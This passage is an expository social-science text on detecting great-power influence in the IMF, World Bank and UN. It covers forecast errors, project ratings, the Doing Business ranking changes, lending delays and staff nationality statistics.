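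An effect of 5 points is suspiciously large when inflation outside the rich countries averaged 9.3 per cent. The coefficient on the forecast, which Dreher and colleagues include as a control, may help to explain this. It is 1.12, and because e = F − R, this implies that when the forecast for a country rose by one point, its actual inflation was 0.12 points lower, other things equal. The forecasts therefore explained almost none of the changes in inflation within a country, and the political estimates depend heavily on unexpected swings in actual inflation. A few countries with wild swings could greatly affect those estimates. However, a second method, in which the coefficient was only 0.14, gave similar results for elections.

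The benchmark also has weaknesses. An optimistic forecast can calm investors and so lower inflation, which shrinks the error and hides the bias. Forecasts for borrowers may also assume that the government will keep its promises to the Fund. If the IMF lets friendly governments break theirs, inflation will exceed the forecast even though nobody altered the forecast. That would still be favouritism, but in the enforcement of the loan. Seven years of data also contain few elections per country, so chance errors might not average out.

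### Marking finished projects

World Bank project ratings offer a different benchmark, because two sets of people judge the same project. *What influences World Bank project evaluations?* (Kilby and Michaelowa, 2016) describes the process. When a project ends, the staff who supervised it write a report and rate the outcome. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then picks some projects for a second review, usually including a visit to the country, and gives its own rating. Since 1997 it has aimed to review a quarter of projects. The head of the group answers to the board and may not return to a job in the Bank's lending departments, which should make the second rating more independent.

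Kilby and Michaelowa tested whether the second rating depended on politics among projects with the same first rating. *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?* (Kersting and Kilby 2016) reproduces the main result, which covers 1,500 projects in 120 countries. The second rating was 0.22 points higher on a six-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.35) if the borrower was an elected member of the Security Council when the evaluators reported. This is equivalent to raising 22 of every 100 projects by one grade.

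The timing makes this result persuasive. The project was already over, so a Council seat could not have improved it. Membership when the Bank approved the project, or when staff gave the first rating, had no detectable effect on the second rating. Kilby and Michaelowa found no effect for the other political measures they tried, but this estimate is 3.5 times its standard error and would remain statistically significant after a correction for twenty tests.

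It is less clear that the United States was responsible. Kersting and Kilby found an increase of 0.29 points under divided government and 0.06 otherwise, which fits the idea that presidents turn to the Bank when Congress is difficult. But the gap of 0.23 is only about 1.5 standard errors. A flattering review also seems a small reward for a vote on the Council. Evaluators may just be more careful about offending a government that is in the news.

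The comparison also misses any bias that staff and evaluators share, such as when both overrate a friendly country's project. Staff have a motive to overrate projects because the ratings feed into the assessment of project managers, as Malik and Stone point out in their 2018 study of corporate influence at the Bank. They found inflated evaluations where American or Japanese multinationals were involved, but no consistent sign of geopolitical favours.

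Biased ratings would also undermine research that uses them to test whether political lending does harm. *The Costs of Favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen and colleagues, 2013) reports that projects granted to Security Council members were no more likely than others to get a bad rating, except in countries with high short-term debt. The bias Kilby and Michaelowa found probably does not explain this result, because it applies to countries on the Council at the time of the review, and most would have left the Council by the time a project ended.

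### The *Doing Business* rankings

Statistics can show that ratings follow politics, but not who changed them or why. Investigators examining the World Bank's *Doing Business* report also had emails and interviews. The report ranked about 190 economies each year by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rank.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, published *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* in September 2021. In a draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen from 78th place to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about earlier rankings, and the Bank's leaders were asking member governments, including China, for more capital. According to WilmerHale, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed the team to look for a change of method that would help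 China. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and an adviser pressed for changes to specific data. The team changed several of China's answers, and the published report put China back in 78th place.

Georgieva, who by 2021 was managing director of the IMF, denied wrongdoing. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. WilmerHale also found that staff had altered data for the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. The Bank ended the series.

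Someone monitoring the published rankings statistically would almost certainly have missed the change made for China, because its rank was the same two years running. A ranking also can't be checked against a later outcome, as a forecast can. Researchers testing for favours to America's friends would have looked at the wrong countries. A researcher who expected the Bank to favour governments whose money it needed might have singled out China beforehand, but one country's ranking in one year could not have shown whether it was a favour. And anyone searching for undeserved promotions would have overlooked Azerbaijan, which was ranked 34th in the 2020 edition but should have been 28th by the Bank's own later calculation.

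Comparing the drafts with the published report would have worked much better. If late corrections usually move a country by a place or two, a rise of seven places shortly before publication stands out, whichever government benefits. But the monitor would have needed access to the drafts and a record of each change, and outsiders had neither. The Bank learned of the problem from internal reports in June 2020, more than two and a half years after it published China's ranking.

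## Timing: when decisions are made and whom the delay hurts

An international lender's rules set out what a country must do to get money, but rarely how soon the money must arrive. A great power can therefore exert influence without changing the size or terms of any loan, by getting staff to speed up a friend's request or delay an opponent's. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) gives the example of Pakistan, which lost access to IMF money after testing a nuclear weapon and regained it when it agreed to help the American-led operation in Afghanistan in 2001, even though its economic management was poor throughout.

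Delay is easy to excuse because large projects often run late for ordinary reasons, but it can hurt a government that faces an election or has debts to repay. Researchers measure delay by the days between the start of work on a project and the board's approval, the months until a borrower receives a set share of its loan, or the length of a suspension after a borrower breaks a condition.

### Waits that have not ended

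Some delays continue past the end of the data. Suppose a researcher follows five suspended loans for a year. Three resume after 3, 5 and 8 months, and two are still suspended after 12. The average for the three that resumed is 5.3 months, which is too short because it leaves out the longest suspensions. Counting the other two as 12 months raises the average to 8, which is still too short.

Duration models count each unfinished suspension as having lasted at least 12 months. They estimate the hazard, the chance that a suspension ends in a given month if it has not ended already. The five loans spent 3 + 5 + 8 + 12 + 12 = 40 months in suspension, and three of the suspensions ended, so the hazard is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent a month. If the hazard is constant, the average suspension lasts 40/3, or 13.3 months.

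The hazard may also rise or fall as time passes. A common version, the Weibull model, allows for this:

h(t) = p·tᵖ⁻¹·exp(b₀ + b₁X)

Here t is the time already spent waiting, and X is a characteristic of the country, such as how much American aid it receives. If p is above 1, a wait becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, and if p is below 1, it becomes less likely to end. A positive b₁ means that countries with a higher X wait less. When p is 1, doubling the hazard halves the average wait.

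These models assume that the reason a case is unfinished is unrelated to how long it would have lasted. That is reasonable if the data stop on a certain date, but not if borrowers withdraw because they expect a long wait.

### How quickly the World Bank prepares projects

The World Bank publishes the date on which its board approves a project, but not the date on which staff start work. Kilby (2013), in *The political economy of project preparation*, estimated the missing dates from project numbers, which the Bank now issues roughly in sequence when it opens a file. Among projects with similar numbers, the earliest to reach the board show roughly when staff opened the files. The others took longer to prepare. In equation form,

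approval date = a + c × project number + v + u

where v is a random error, because the Bank does not open files at a steady rate, and u is the preparation time, which cannot be negative. The model lets the average of u depend on the project and the country. Economists call this a stochastic frontier model and developed it to measure how far firms fall short of the most efficient ones.

Kilby's 2011 draft of *The Political Economy of Project Preparation* covers more than 3,600 projects in 119 countries, approved between 1994 and mid-2010. A typical project took 528 days to prepare. Preparation took 126 fewer days for countries one standard deviation closer to the United States on important General Assembly votes, and 97 fewer days for countries that had been on the Security Council two years before approval. More recent membership had no significant effect, perhaps because much of the preparation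 was already done.

Faster preparation could explain why Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that Council members got more World Bank projects but not larger loans. But faster preparation alone only brings projects forward. If preparation became 97 days shorter, a country that normally gets two projects a year would gain about half a project once, then lose it when preparation returned to normal. A researcher who counted projects only during the country's term would wrongly treat the early projects as additional.

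The estimate for voting is less secure than the estimate for a Council seat. Kilby could not include year fixed effects, because the model uses approval dates to work out when projects began. Countries voted with the United States less and less over the period, so any unrelated trend in preparation times could produce a false relationship. When he removed the trend from the voting scores, the coefficient fell by almost two-thirds. The same change in alignment then implied a reduction in preparation time of about 10 per cent, or roughly 50 days. In the older part of the sample, which contains no unfinished projects, the reduction was closer to 30 per cent. The effect of a Council seat stayed between about 15 and 20 per cent in every version.

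The draft also has no country fixed effects, so it partly compares different countries. Friendly governments might have better-organized ministries, which could shorten preparation. But most country characteristics, including income, made little difference to preparation time, which suggests that the Bank's staff largely determined how long preparation took.

Rushing a project can hurt the favoured country too. Kilby (2015), in *Assessing the impact of World Bank preparation on project outcomes*, found that projects with longer preparation were more likely to get satisfactory ratings. A government that gets its project three months early may therefore get a worse one. If staff are busy, another country's project may also have to wait.

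### Payments before elections

A government facing an election wants money to spend before the vote. Approving a new project in time is difficult, but the World Bank can speed up or slow down payments on a project already running. In *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2014), a draft of an article published in 2016, Kersting and Kilby tested whether the timing of these payments favoured governments close to the United States.

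The study covers 5,367 investment projects approved between 1984 and 2010 and measures how many months each took to pay out a quarter of its money, which was 36 on average. The data include 316 competitive elections for national leaders in 89 countries. The regressions have country fixed effects and allow the effect of an approaching election to vary with the government's General Assembly votes. The table shows the predicted number of months for governments one standard deviation above and below the average alignment.

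| | No election approaching | Election approaching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the United States | 32.7 | 30.4 | −2.3 |
| Further from the United States | 39.6 | 41.9 | +2.3 |

An approaching election therefore widened the gap between the two groups by about 4.6 months. If all governments pressed harder for money before elections, payments should have become faster for both groups. Slow projects are also more likely to overlap with an election, which could make elections look like a cause of delay, but this should affect both groups too. Kersting and Kilby avoided this problem in a second analysis of more than 400,000 monthly observations and found a similar pattern.

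For 808 projects, payments had not reached a quarter by the time the project or the data ended. The main results count these projects as reaching that point in the last month observed. When they are excluded, the coefficients imply that elections still sped up payments to friendly governments by a little over two months, but slowed payments to other governments by less than one month. The evidence for helping friends is therefore stronger than the evidence for punishing opponents. Kersting and Kilby did not use a duration model because such models can give unreliable estimates when they include a separate constant for every country.

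The result also held after excluding the 80 elections that did not take place on schedule and after accounting for IMF programmes. Uncontested elections had no detectable effect, but there were only 13 of them, so this is weak support. The result was the same whether alignment was measured on important votes or ordinary ones, so the United States may have been supporting like-minded governments rather than paying for particular votes.

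They found no such pattern for the Bank's budget loans or for new loan commitments. Budget loans pay out quickly anyway, usually reaching a quarter of the loan within six months, and voters may dislike the policies attached to them. Governments close to the United States may still be better at meeting the Bank's requirements for payment when they have a strong reason to hurry.

### How long the IMF suspends a loan

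When a borrower misses one of its targets, IMF payments usually stop automatically. The board later decides when to resume them and may soften the conditions first. Stone (2004) therefore reasons that politics, if it matters, should affect the length of a suspension more than its start. Using monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000, he estimates a Weibull model of what he calls the punishment interval, the time during which a country cannot draw on the Fund after going off track.

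Economic data helped to predict when suspensions began. For example, a sharp fall in foreign reserves made a suspension more likely. But reserves, inflation and domestic credit, which are central to IMF programmes, had no clear effect on how long a suspension lasted once Stone accounted for short-term debt.

American aid shortened suspensions, which lasted almost 24 months for the countries that received the least aid and less than 6 for those that received the most. An increase of one standard deviation in aid shortened them by anywhere from less than one month to 3.5 months. Aid from Britain and France had no detectable effect, nor did voting with the United States in the General Assembly.

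The aid result depends heavily on Egypt. In Stone's model, b₁ is 0.00053 for each million dollars of aid, and p is close to 1. At 2 billion dollars a year, roughly what Egypt received in the early 1990s, the hazard is 2.9 times as high as with no aid. At the average of 32 million dollars, it is only about 2 per cent higher. Egypt was important enough in the Middle East to win large debt relief and, according to Stone, near immunity from IMF conditions. That makes it a good example of favouritism but weak evidence about countries that received ordinary amounts of aid.

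Countries tied to patrons other than the United States also had shorter suspensions. Suspensions were almost 17 months shorter for members of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France guarantees, and about a year shorter for Commonwealth members, though the range for the Commonwealth runs from two weeks to two years. African countries that voted with France also started receiving money again sooner. Members of these groups did not stay in good standing any longer than other countries, which suggests that better economic policy does not explain their shorter suspensions.

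Recipients of American aid had shorter but more frequent suspensions. Stone attributes the frequency to governments having less reason to keep their promises when they expect a short punishment. This fits the data, though Egypt again accounts for much of the variation in aid. His measure of standing also treats a country with no current programme like one whose programme is suspended, so some of the longest intervals may reflect governments that chose not to return to the Fund.

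Suspensions may shorten a government's time in office. Stone estimates that African cabinet governments lasted more than a year longer when their IMF programmes were in good standing, and at least four months longer with 95 per cent confidence. The causation could run the other way, because a government about to fall is less likely to meet its targets.

### Separating political delay from complexity and crisis

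A decision can take a long time because the project is complicated or the borrower is in turmoil. Complexity is easier to allow for, because much of it appears in the project's records. In Kilby's draft, top-ups to existing projects took 112 days to prepare, compared with 669 for other projects. Budget loans took 240 days less than other lending, and a loan one standard deviation larger than average took 82 days more. If countries close to the United States asked for more top-ups, their loans would be prepared faster even without favouritism. Kilby controlled for these differences and then excluded top-ups, and countries close to the United States still waited less. However, such controls would miss a favour if staff gave one of these countries a budget loan because it is quicker than a project.

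Crises can speed decisions up, because the Bank prepares emergency loans quickly, or slow them down, because fighting may keep its staff out of the country. In Kilby's data, war had no clear effect on preparation time, and accounting separately for emergency loans did not change the other results. Stone controlled for civil disorder and for the risk that a government would fall. In his simpler models, suspensions lasted longer in countries whose central authority had collapsed, such as Somalia, and the collapse can explain this without foreign pressure.

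Records of how long each stage took would help more than any of these controls. Suppose a friendly country's project takes 400 days and another country's takes 600. If the borrowers' ministries had the files for 150 and 330 of those days, the lender's staff had them for 250 and 270, so 180 of the 200 extra days were spent inside the borrower's government. A researcher would still need to check why the ministries had the files, because the lender's staff can delay a project by repeatedly sending it back with questions.

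Elections and Security Council terms are useful because neither makes a project such as a dam less complex. If projects progress faster at these times only for countries that matter to the dominant member, their complexity is unlikely to explain the difference. A crisis is harder to rule out as the cause, since it may also bring on an early election.

### Decisions against the dominant member's interests

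When a loan meets the IMF's criteria and suits Washington, its approval reveals little about who decided. Cases are most informative when the criteria call for something the dominant member would dislike, such as suspending an ally or lending to an opponent. If the organization holds back in such a case, shared interests cannot explain why. Researchers can check whether it makes these decisions later, less often or in a weaker form than comparable decisions about other countries.

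Suspending a recipient of American aid is a decision of this kind, so Stone's study gives part of the answer. These suspensions ended sooner than others but were not rarer overall. Aid recipients may have broken more conditions, however, so a proper test would divide the number of suspensions by the number of broken conditions. It would also measure how long the Fund took to act on each breach.

These cases are scarce partly because the dominant member can prevent them. Brookings' *The fate of the World Bank during a divided US government*, a 2018 commentary, reports that the United States made it known that it would not support an IMF rescue of Turkey while the country held an American pastor, Andrew Brunson. A government that hears this may never apply, leaving no decision to study. Staff may also hold such a loan back before it reaches the board.

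Recorded American votes against loans are a poor substitute, partly because they leave out pressure that worked before the vote. They also include votes that the White House may not care much about. Kersting and Kilby note that Congress requires the American director to vote against certain projects, such as those producing palm oil or steel in competition with American firms.

The remedy is again to start counting earlier, from the date of the application or the broken condition, and to include cases that never reach a decision. Suppose staff begin work on 20 projects that the dominant member dislikes and 20 similar ones that it does not mind. The board approves all 20 uncontroversial projects after 300 days each. It also approves ten of the disliked projects after 300 days each, but the other ten are still waiting after 900. Comparing only approved projects shows no delay. Counting all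 the waiting time gives one approval per 300 days in the uncontroversial group and one per 1,200 days in the disliked group (12,000 days divided by ten approvals).

Applications that governments never made would still be missing from the data. An organization may also resist some kinds of pressure more than others. The Brookings commentary argues that the World Bank, whose business is lending, would resist pressure to cut loans more than pressure to increase them. Evidence that American opponents still get their loans would therefore not rule out favours for American friends.

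### Influence that comes and goes

If the United States controlled the World Bank all the time, signs of favouritism should appear in most years. Kersting and Kilby (2021; working paper 2016) tested this by re-running four earlier studies that one or both of them had written and comparing years of divided and unified government.

The first study was their own on elections, and the second was the study of project ratings, where the bias also came mainly from divided years. The third examined whether the Bank reduced payments on budget loans when a borrower had high inflation or failed to devalue its currency, which are rough signs of broken loan conditions. The fourth examined payments on all loans after approval, when the board no longer has a formal role, so any American influence must be informal. The third and fourth measured friendship by how much more often a country sided with the United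 States on important General Assembly votes than on others.

The table gives the coefficients from the working paper, with approximate standard errors in brackets. The units differ from row to row, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

| Advantage for countries friendly to the United States | Divided government | Unified government |
|---|---|---|
| Less loss of payments when inflation is high | 0.79 (0.24) | −2.44 (3.01) |
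| Greater chance of any payment that year | 2.25 (0.65) | 0.17 (1.02) |
| Larger payments | 0.51 (0.17) | 0.26 (0.48) |
| Faster payments before elections (negative is faster) | −64.4 (19.6) | −10.6 (24.0) |

In all four studies, the estimates are significant under divided government but not under unified government. But if the estimates are independent, every difference between the columns is smaller than two standard errors. So Kersting and Kilby do not claim that influence disappears under unified government, or that it is significantly weaker in any one study. They rely on the same pattern appearing in all four. This is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the studies all concern the same lender and largely the same years.

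The inflation result is especially uncertain. If American pressure had protected friends and then stopped, the Bank should have cut payments to friends and others alike when inflation was high. The study detected no cuts for either group under unified government, but with only 223 observations it could easily have missed them. Unified government was also uncommon between 1984 and 2012, occurring mainly in 1993–94, 2003–06 and 2009–10. The last of these periods coincided with a financial crisis that led the Bank to double its lending.

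Even so, the pattern makes some other explanations less likely. Governments close to the United States may be better at collecting their money before elections, but that skill should not depend on who controls Congress. American voting shares at the Bank do not change with congressional elections, so staff who were only anticipating the board's votes should favour the same countries every year. The results fit better with an administration that turns to the Bank when its own aid is harder to use. Foncillas and colleagues later found a similar pattern in World Bank lending to Security Council members.

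Kersting and Kilby did not re-run the study of preparation times because, without exact starting dates, they could not tell whether government was divided while staff were preparing each project. The results also may not apply to the IMF. In *The International Monetary Fund*, Steinwand and Stone (2007) reviewed research on the Fund and found evidence of political influence at every stage of its lending, though that influence may not be present every year.

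An estimate that pools all years is an average, which makes it weak evidence of constant control. If a president presses the Bank only when Congress is obstructive, the average overstates influence in ordinary years and understates it in years of obstruction. Certain allies could still have a permanent advantage alongside this pattern, but country fixed effects would absorb it. The United States may also have been able to influence the Bank throughout but seldom needed to. A monitor who looked only at years when the dominant member could easily act alone might find no influence and wrongly conclude that it had no informal power.

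## Staff nationality: whose nationals hold the posts

Staff prepare the decisions that a board approves, so a state that wants influence has a reason to get its nationals hired. Governments compete hard for senior jobs. Novosad and Werker (2014), in *Who Runs the International System?*, quote a source who told the *Guardian* in 2010 that Britain could not conceivably go without one of the UN's top five posts.

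Staff nationality is also much easier to observe than a telephone call, because UN organizations publish it every year. It is harder to decide how many posts a country should have, and harder still to show that its nationals use those posts on its behalf.

### The over-representation ratio

The over-representation ratio is a country's share of posts divided by the share that a chosen benchmark would give it:

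R = (country's posts / all posts) / benchmark share

A ratio of 1 means the country has its benchmark share, and a ratio of 2 means it has twice that share.

The IMF had 477 American professionals in 2004 and 366 in 2015, a fall of 23 per cent. If the whole professional staff numbered 2,000 in both years, a figure assumed here for illustration, Americans held 24 per cent of the posts in 2004 and 18 per cent in 2015. Dividing these shares by the US share of world population, about 4.5 per cent, gives ratios of 5.3 and 4.1. Dividing them by the US share of IMF votes, about 17 per cent, gives 1.4 and 1.1. In 2015, Americans were therefore heavily over-represented relative to population but close to their expected share relative to votes. A different staff total would change both ratios, but the population ratio would still be 3.8 times the vote ratio (17/4.5).

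Americans held 7.4 per cent of international professional posts across the UN system at the end of 2024 (3,468 of 46,585), according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Personnel Statistics* (2025).

| Benchmark | Share it would give Americans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 193 member states | 0.5% | 14 |
| Population | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| Financial contributions | about 25% | 0.3 |

Researchers can compare a state's share of posts with its share of population to judge fairness between people, or with its share of votes to look for informal influence, since votes measure its formal say. But votes and contributions already reflect power. If a rich state used its money to get jobs in proportion to what it paid, its share of posts would equal its share of contributions and nothing would look unusual.

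### The UN's own targets

Under the UN Charter, competence and integrity come first in hiring, but staff should also come from as wide a geographical range as possible. The Secretariat, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) therefore give each member state a target range of posts, based on membership, population and assessed contributions. The International Labour Organization (ILO) bases its ranges on contributions alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) informally considers a large contributor under-represented if its share of posts is less than half its share of the regular budget.

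GAO's *State Department Should Better Assess Its Efforts to Increase Employment of Americans* (2024) compared these targets with the number of Americans at all five organizations from 2015 to 2022. The number was below target at every organization in every year, except at WHO in 2022, when it equaled the minimum. The table gives the 2022 figures. The last column is the minimum divided by the number of posts the organization used to calculate it. WHO did not disclose its number of posts.

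| | Americans | Target | Share of filled posts | Minimum as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 374 | 394–533 | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| WHO | 188 | 188–255 | 7.4% | – |
| FAO | 106 | 145–196 | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| IAEA | 116 | 146 | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| ILO | 59 | 112–149 | 7.2% | 14.3% |

Except at the IAEA, the targets are based on a budgeted or notional number of posts, which can differ from the number filled. The Secretariat had 3,734 posts under the system but only 3,216 staff in them. Americans would have been within the range if the Secretariat had calculated it from filled posts. By the same calculation, their shortfall at the FAO would have shrunk from 39 people to about 8, but at the ILO they would still have had only about half the minimum.

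WHO had not updated the number of posts used to calculate its targets since 1996, which helps to explain why Americans met the WHO target with 7.4 per cent of the posts but missed the FAO target with 9.8 per cent. WHO's targets also make India look heavily over-represented, with 143 staff against a range of 7 to 14, even though India's share of WHO posts (less than 6 per cent) was only about 0.3 times its share of the world's population (about 18 per cent).

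A change of benchmark can also look like a change in representation. In January 2024 the Secretariat extended its ranges to more posts, including those in peacekeeping and political missions funded by the regular budget. According to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), 435 Americans held covered posts that October, against a new range of 543 to 734. That was 61 more than in 2022, but the shortfall from the minimum had grown from 20 to 108.

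About a quarter of the covered posts were vacant or had holders who did not count towards the ranges. Americans made up 11.2 per cent of the staff who did count, again more than the 10.6 per cent that the US minimum represents. China's shortfall is harder to explain this way. It had 152 staff against a range of 413 to 558, and its 3.9 per cent share of the counted staff was below the 8.1 per cent that its minimum represents.

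The number of under-represented states also fell during 2024, from 39 to 31. The Secretary-General's annual staff report, *Состав Секретариата* (United Nations, 2025), attributes the drop mainly to the additional posts.

A shortfall need not mean that an organization avoids hiring a country's nationals. Americans left all five organizations at higher rates than their colleagues, and those who spoke to GAO complained of slow hiring and unclear pay. In the Secretary-General's report, applicants from under-represented states had the highest success rate. Researchers with application data can distinguish a lack of candidates from bias in selection. If Americans were 5 per cent of applicants and 7 per cent of appointees, for example, a shortfall would be hard to attribute to bias in selection.

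A surplus may reflect the location of an organization's offices rather than a government's efforts, because people who live nearby are more likely to apply. Kenya, which hosts one of the UN's main offices, had 88 Secretariat staff against a range of 5 to 22. Italy, which hosts the FAO, had 47 FAO staff against a range of 24 to 32.

### Senior posts, and posts that stay with one country

A headcount gives a junior analyst and a director the same weight, but researchers can instead weight each post by its importance. Suppose an organization has 90 junior posts with a weight of 1 and 10 senior posts with a weight of 5, for a total weight of 140. A country whose nationals hold nine junior posts and one senior post has 10 per cent of the posts and 10 per cent of the weight. A country whose nationals hold five of each also has 10 per cent of the posts, but 21 per cent of the weight (30/140).

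A country's share of posts under the targets and its share of senior posts can move in opposite directions. At the IAEA, the American share of posts under the targets fell from 11 to 10 per cent between 2015 and 2022, while the American share of senior posts doubled from 11 to 22 per cent. At the Secretariat, the American share of senior posts fell from 14 to 10 per cent. The IAEA pattern would matter more in an organization where a few people control the sensitive work, as they might in an AGI consortium.

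Some posts stay with one country for so long that the holder's nationality is practically a rule. Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) calls this a national monopoly. Every head of UNICEF from 1947 to 2024 was American, and all six people appointed to lead the UN's humanitarian work between 2007 and 2024 were British. A headcount for any single year would show each of these only as one post.

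If a country's nationals win one senior appointment in ten and each appointment is independent, the chance that six successive heads of a given department all come from that country is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for such a run, even with 80 senior posts in which one could occur.

A monopoly on a post shows that a state can keep it, but not that the state uses it. UNICEF is a more informative case because there is also evidence about its spending. Kuziemko and Werker found that the extra UN aid to Security Council members seemed to come mainly from UNICEF.

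### Sixty years of senior UN officials

Novosad and Werker used the UN's yearbooks to identify about 80 of the Secretariat's most senior officials in each year from 1947 to 2007, then looked up their nationalities. Relative to population, the five most over-represented countries were Sweden, Norway, Finland, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden held 4.3 per cent of the senior posts from 1950 on, about five times its 0.8 per cent share of world income. China held about 1 per cent of the posts. In the published version of the study, two consultants with long UN experience also weighted the posts by importance, which made little difference to the results.

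Ratios can exaggerate the success of small countries. Finland has about 0.1 per cent of the world's people, so a single post out of 80 gives it a ratio of about 12, and losing that post would reduce the ratio to zero. In the UN's early years Americans held more than 30 per cent of the senior posts and were about 6 per cent of the world's people. Their ratio of about 5 was well below Sweden's, but their surplus was some 24 percentage points, compared with about 4 for Sweden. The surplus is more informative than the ratio for a dominant member.

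The published version also examines what helps a country win posts. Investment in diplomacy was the most reliable predictor. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Wealth, democracy, foreign aid and economic size also helped, though less reliably. Neutrality did not help, which counts against the idea that Nordic officials do well because their countries take no sides. Novosad and Werker acknowledge that their measure mixes a state's ability to win posts with its desire for them. A small country may try harder at the UN because it has fewer other routes to influence than the United States does.

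The American share of senior posts fell until about 1980, and most of the lost posts went to early allies, mainly in Western Europe. To see whether this reduced American influence, the study weights each country's posts by how closely its General Assembly votes match those of the United States. Suppose Americans hold 10 per cent of the posts, allies with a similarity of 0.8 hold 40 per cent, and other countries with a similarity of 0.3 hold 50 per cent. The weighted score is 0.10 + 0.32 + 0.15 = 0.57. If the allies' similarity falls to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45, even though each group holds the same share of posts.

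Novosad and Werker found that the allies' votes in the General Assembly moved away from those of the United States, especially from the 1980s, though the Secretariat remained more pro-American than the world as a whole. Part of this shift may reflect only changes in the Assembly's agenda. The score also depends on the assumption that a Swedish official, for example, thinks the way the Swedish government votes.

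### When a national runs the agency

Comparisons between countries can't show whether holding a top post helps a state to get others. A recent study of 25 UN agencies follows each country within each agency from 1996 to 2022. The researchers test whether a country gains professional staff after one of its nationals becomes head or deputy head, using a regression of this form:

ln Pₜ − ln Pₜ₋₁ = β·Leaderₜ₋₁ + controls + country–agency effect + year effect + error

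Here P is the country's number of international professionals at the agency, and Leader is 1 if one of its nationals was head or deputy head the year before. The controls include the country's existing staff, working-age population, income, education, corruption and democracy.

The estimate of β is 0.038, significant at the 1 per cent level, so having a leader raises staff growth by about 4 per cent a year. Other things equal, a country with 100 professionals would gain about four in a year, and a country with ten would gain less than half of one.

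The researchers extend the example to 20 extra staff after five years, which may be too many, because a country that already has unusually many staff in an agency will probably gain fewer the next year. If having 10 per cent more staff slowed the next year's growth by 2 percentage points, the five-year gain would be about 14 per cent instead of 20.

Leadership had no detectable effect on general service staff, the support workers whom agencies usually hire locally. This suggests that leaders were not just opening bigger offices in their own countries, since that should have increased locally hired staff too.

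An event study, which estimates the effect separately for each year before and after an appointment, gives further support. Before a country's first leader took office, its professional staff grew no faster than other countries'. Growth picked up soon afterwards, though in some versions of the analysis the effect then weakened. The increase is therefore unlikely to be the continuation of an earlier trend. But the event study would not detect whether a government had started campaigning for the top job and for lesser posts at the same time.

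Money seems to be part of the explanation. Agencies got more voluntary contributions from countries whose nationals led them, and larger contributions were associated with more professional staff from those countries. Donors often earmark such money for particular programmes and may get to nominate people to work on them. The effect of leadership was also larger in agencies that rely mostly on voluntary funds, although the difference was not statistically significant. But the money may also have helped to win the post, because candidates for top jobs sometimes promise extra aid in return for votes.

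The researchers also used news reports to count cooperative events between agencies and governments. Countries whose nationals led an agency had more of these events, and countries with more events gained more staff. But busy programmes attract both press coverage and new staff, so this is weaker evidence of how leadership affects staffing.

Leaders from rich countries brought clear staffing gains for their compatriots up to 2010 but weaker ones afterwards. For developing countries, the effect became significant only after 2010. Countries with close ties to a leader's home country also gained staff, particularly if they were developing countries. This held whether the researchers measured ties by General Assembly voting or by membership of the same regional organization. It also held when they counted only partners that spoke a different language, so a shared language alone does not explain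 the gains.

A state could therefore gain friendly staff without placing more of its own nationals. But the voting measure applies 2010 scores to the whole period, so for the earlier years it may reflect alignments that formed after the hiring.

### Does nationality bring influence?

Mirko Heinzel, studying the World Bank, and Valentin Lang and co-authors, studying the IMF, find that individual staff members' experience and preferences affect policy. Their findings do not show that staff favour their own governments.

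The strongest cases of national loyalty involve governments that controlled their citizens' careers. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee claimed that the 800 Soviet citizens on the UN staff reported directly to Soviet missions, and that about a quarter of those in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. The committee was hardly neutral, but its description fits a complaint in a 1980 UN newsletter, quoted by Novosad and Werker, that political appointees were often loyal to the governments they depended on for reward or punishment. An official's next employer may therefore be a better guide to loyalty than nationality.

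The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government and requires member states not to try to influence them. These rules are hard to enforce when governments apply pressure in private, but they give officials grounds to refuse. People who choose an international career may also hold different views from their compatriots. Many serve longer than any one government, so an American hired under one president may disagree with the next.

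Staff nationality does not explain some of the best evidence of American influence. Kersting and Kilby found signs of favouritism at the World Bank mainly when the US government was divided, but the Bank does not replace its staff after each congressional election. In 1995 Rubin put pressure on Camdessus, who was French. The World Bank changed China's *Doing Business* ranking under an American president and a Bulgarian chief executive. In each case a state could influence the organization, whoever held the posts, because the organization needed that state's money or cooperation.

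A dominant member may need its own nationals on staff less than other states do, because its finance minister can telephone the head of the organization. If so, the fall in American professionals at the IMF is weak evidence about American power there. Posts may also result from influence rather than create it, if governments value them as rewards for well-connected people.

Organizations have good reasons to hire from many countries that have nothing to do with favours. Staff from a borrowing country may understand its ministries better than outsiders do, and governments may be readier to accept decisions from an organization that employs their citizens. The 25-agency study also found that agencies whose professionals came from fewer countries got lower performance scores, but this result covers only 14 agencies, and the researchers call it no more than suggestive.

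A proper test would compare how the same official treats different projects. In a hypothetical example, projects that benefit French companies take 300 days to approve under other managers and 240 under a French manager, while all other projects take 300 and 280 days respectively. The French manager is 20 days faster in general, so 40 of the 60 days saved on projects that benefit French companies are specific to those projects. The manager's knowledge of French companies could still explain those 40 days, so a researcher would want to check whether the faster projects turned out worse.

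### What headcounts miss

In 2022, the UN's target ranges for staff nationality covered only 7 per cent of the Secretariat's workforce and about a quarter of its professionals. They exclude translators and interpreters, as well as many professionals whose posts depend on voluntary contributions.

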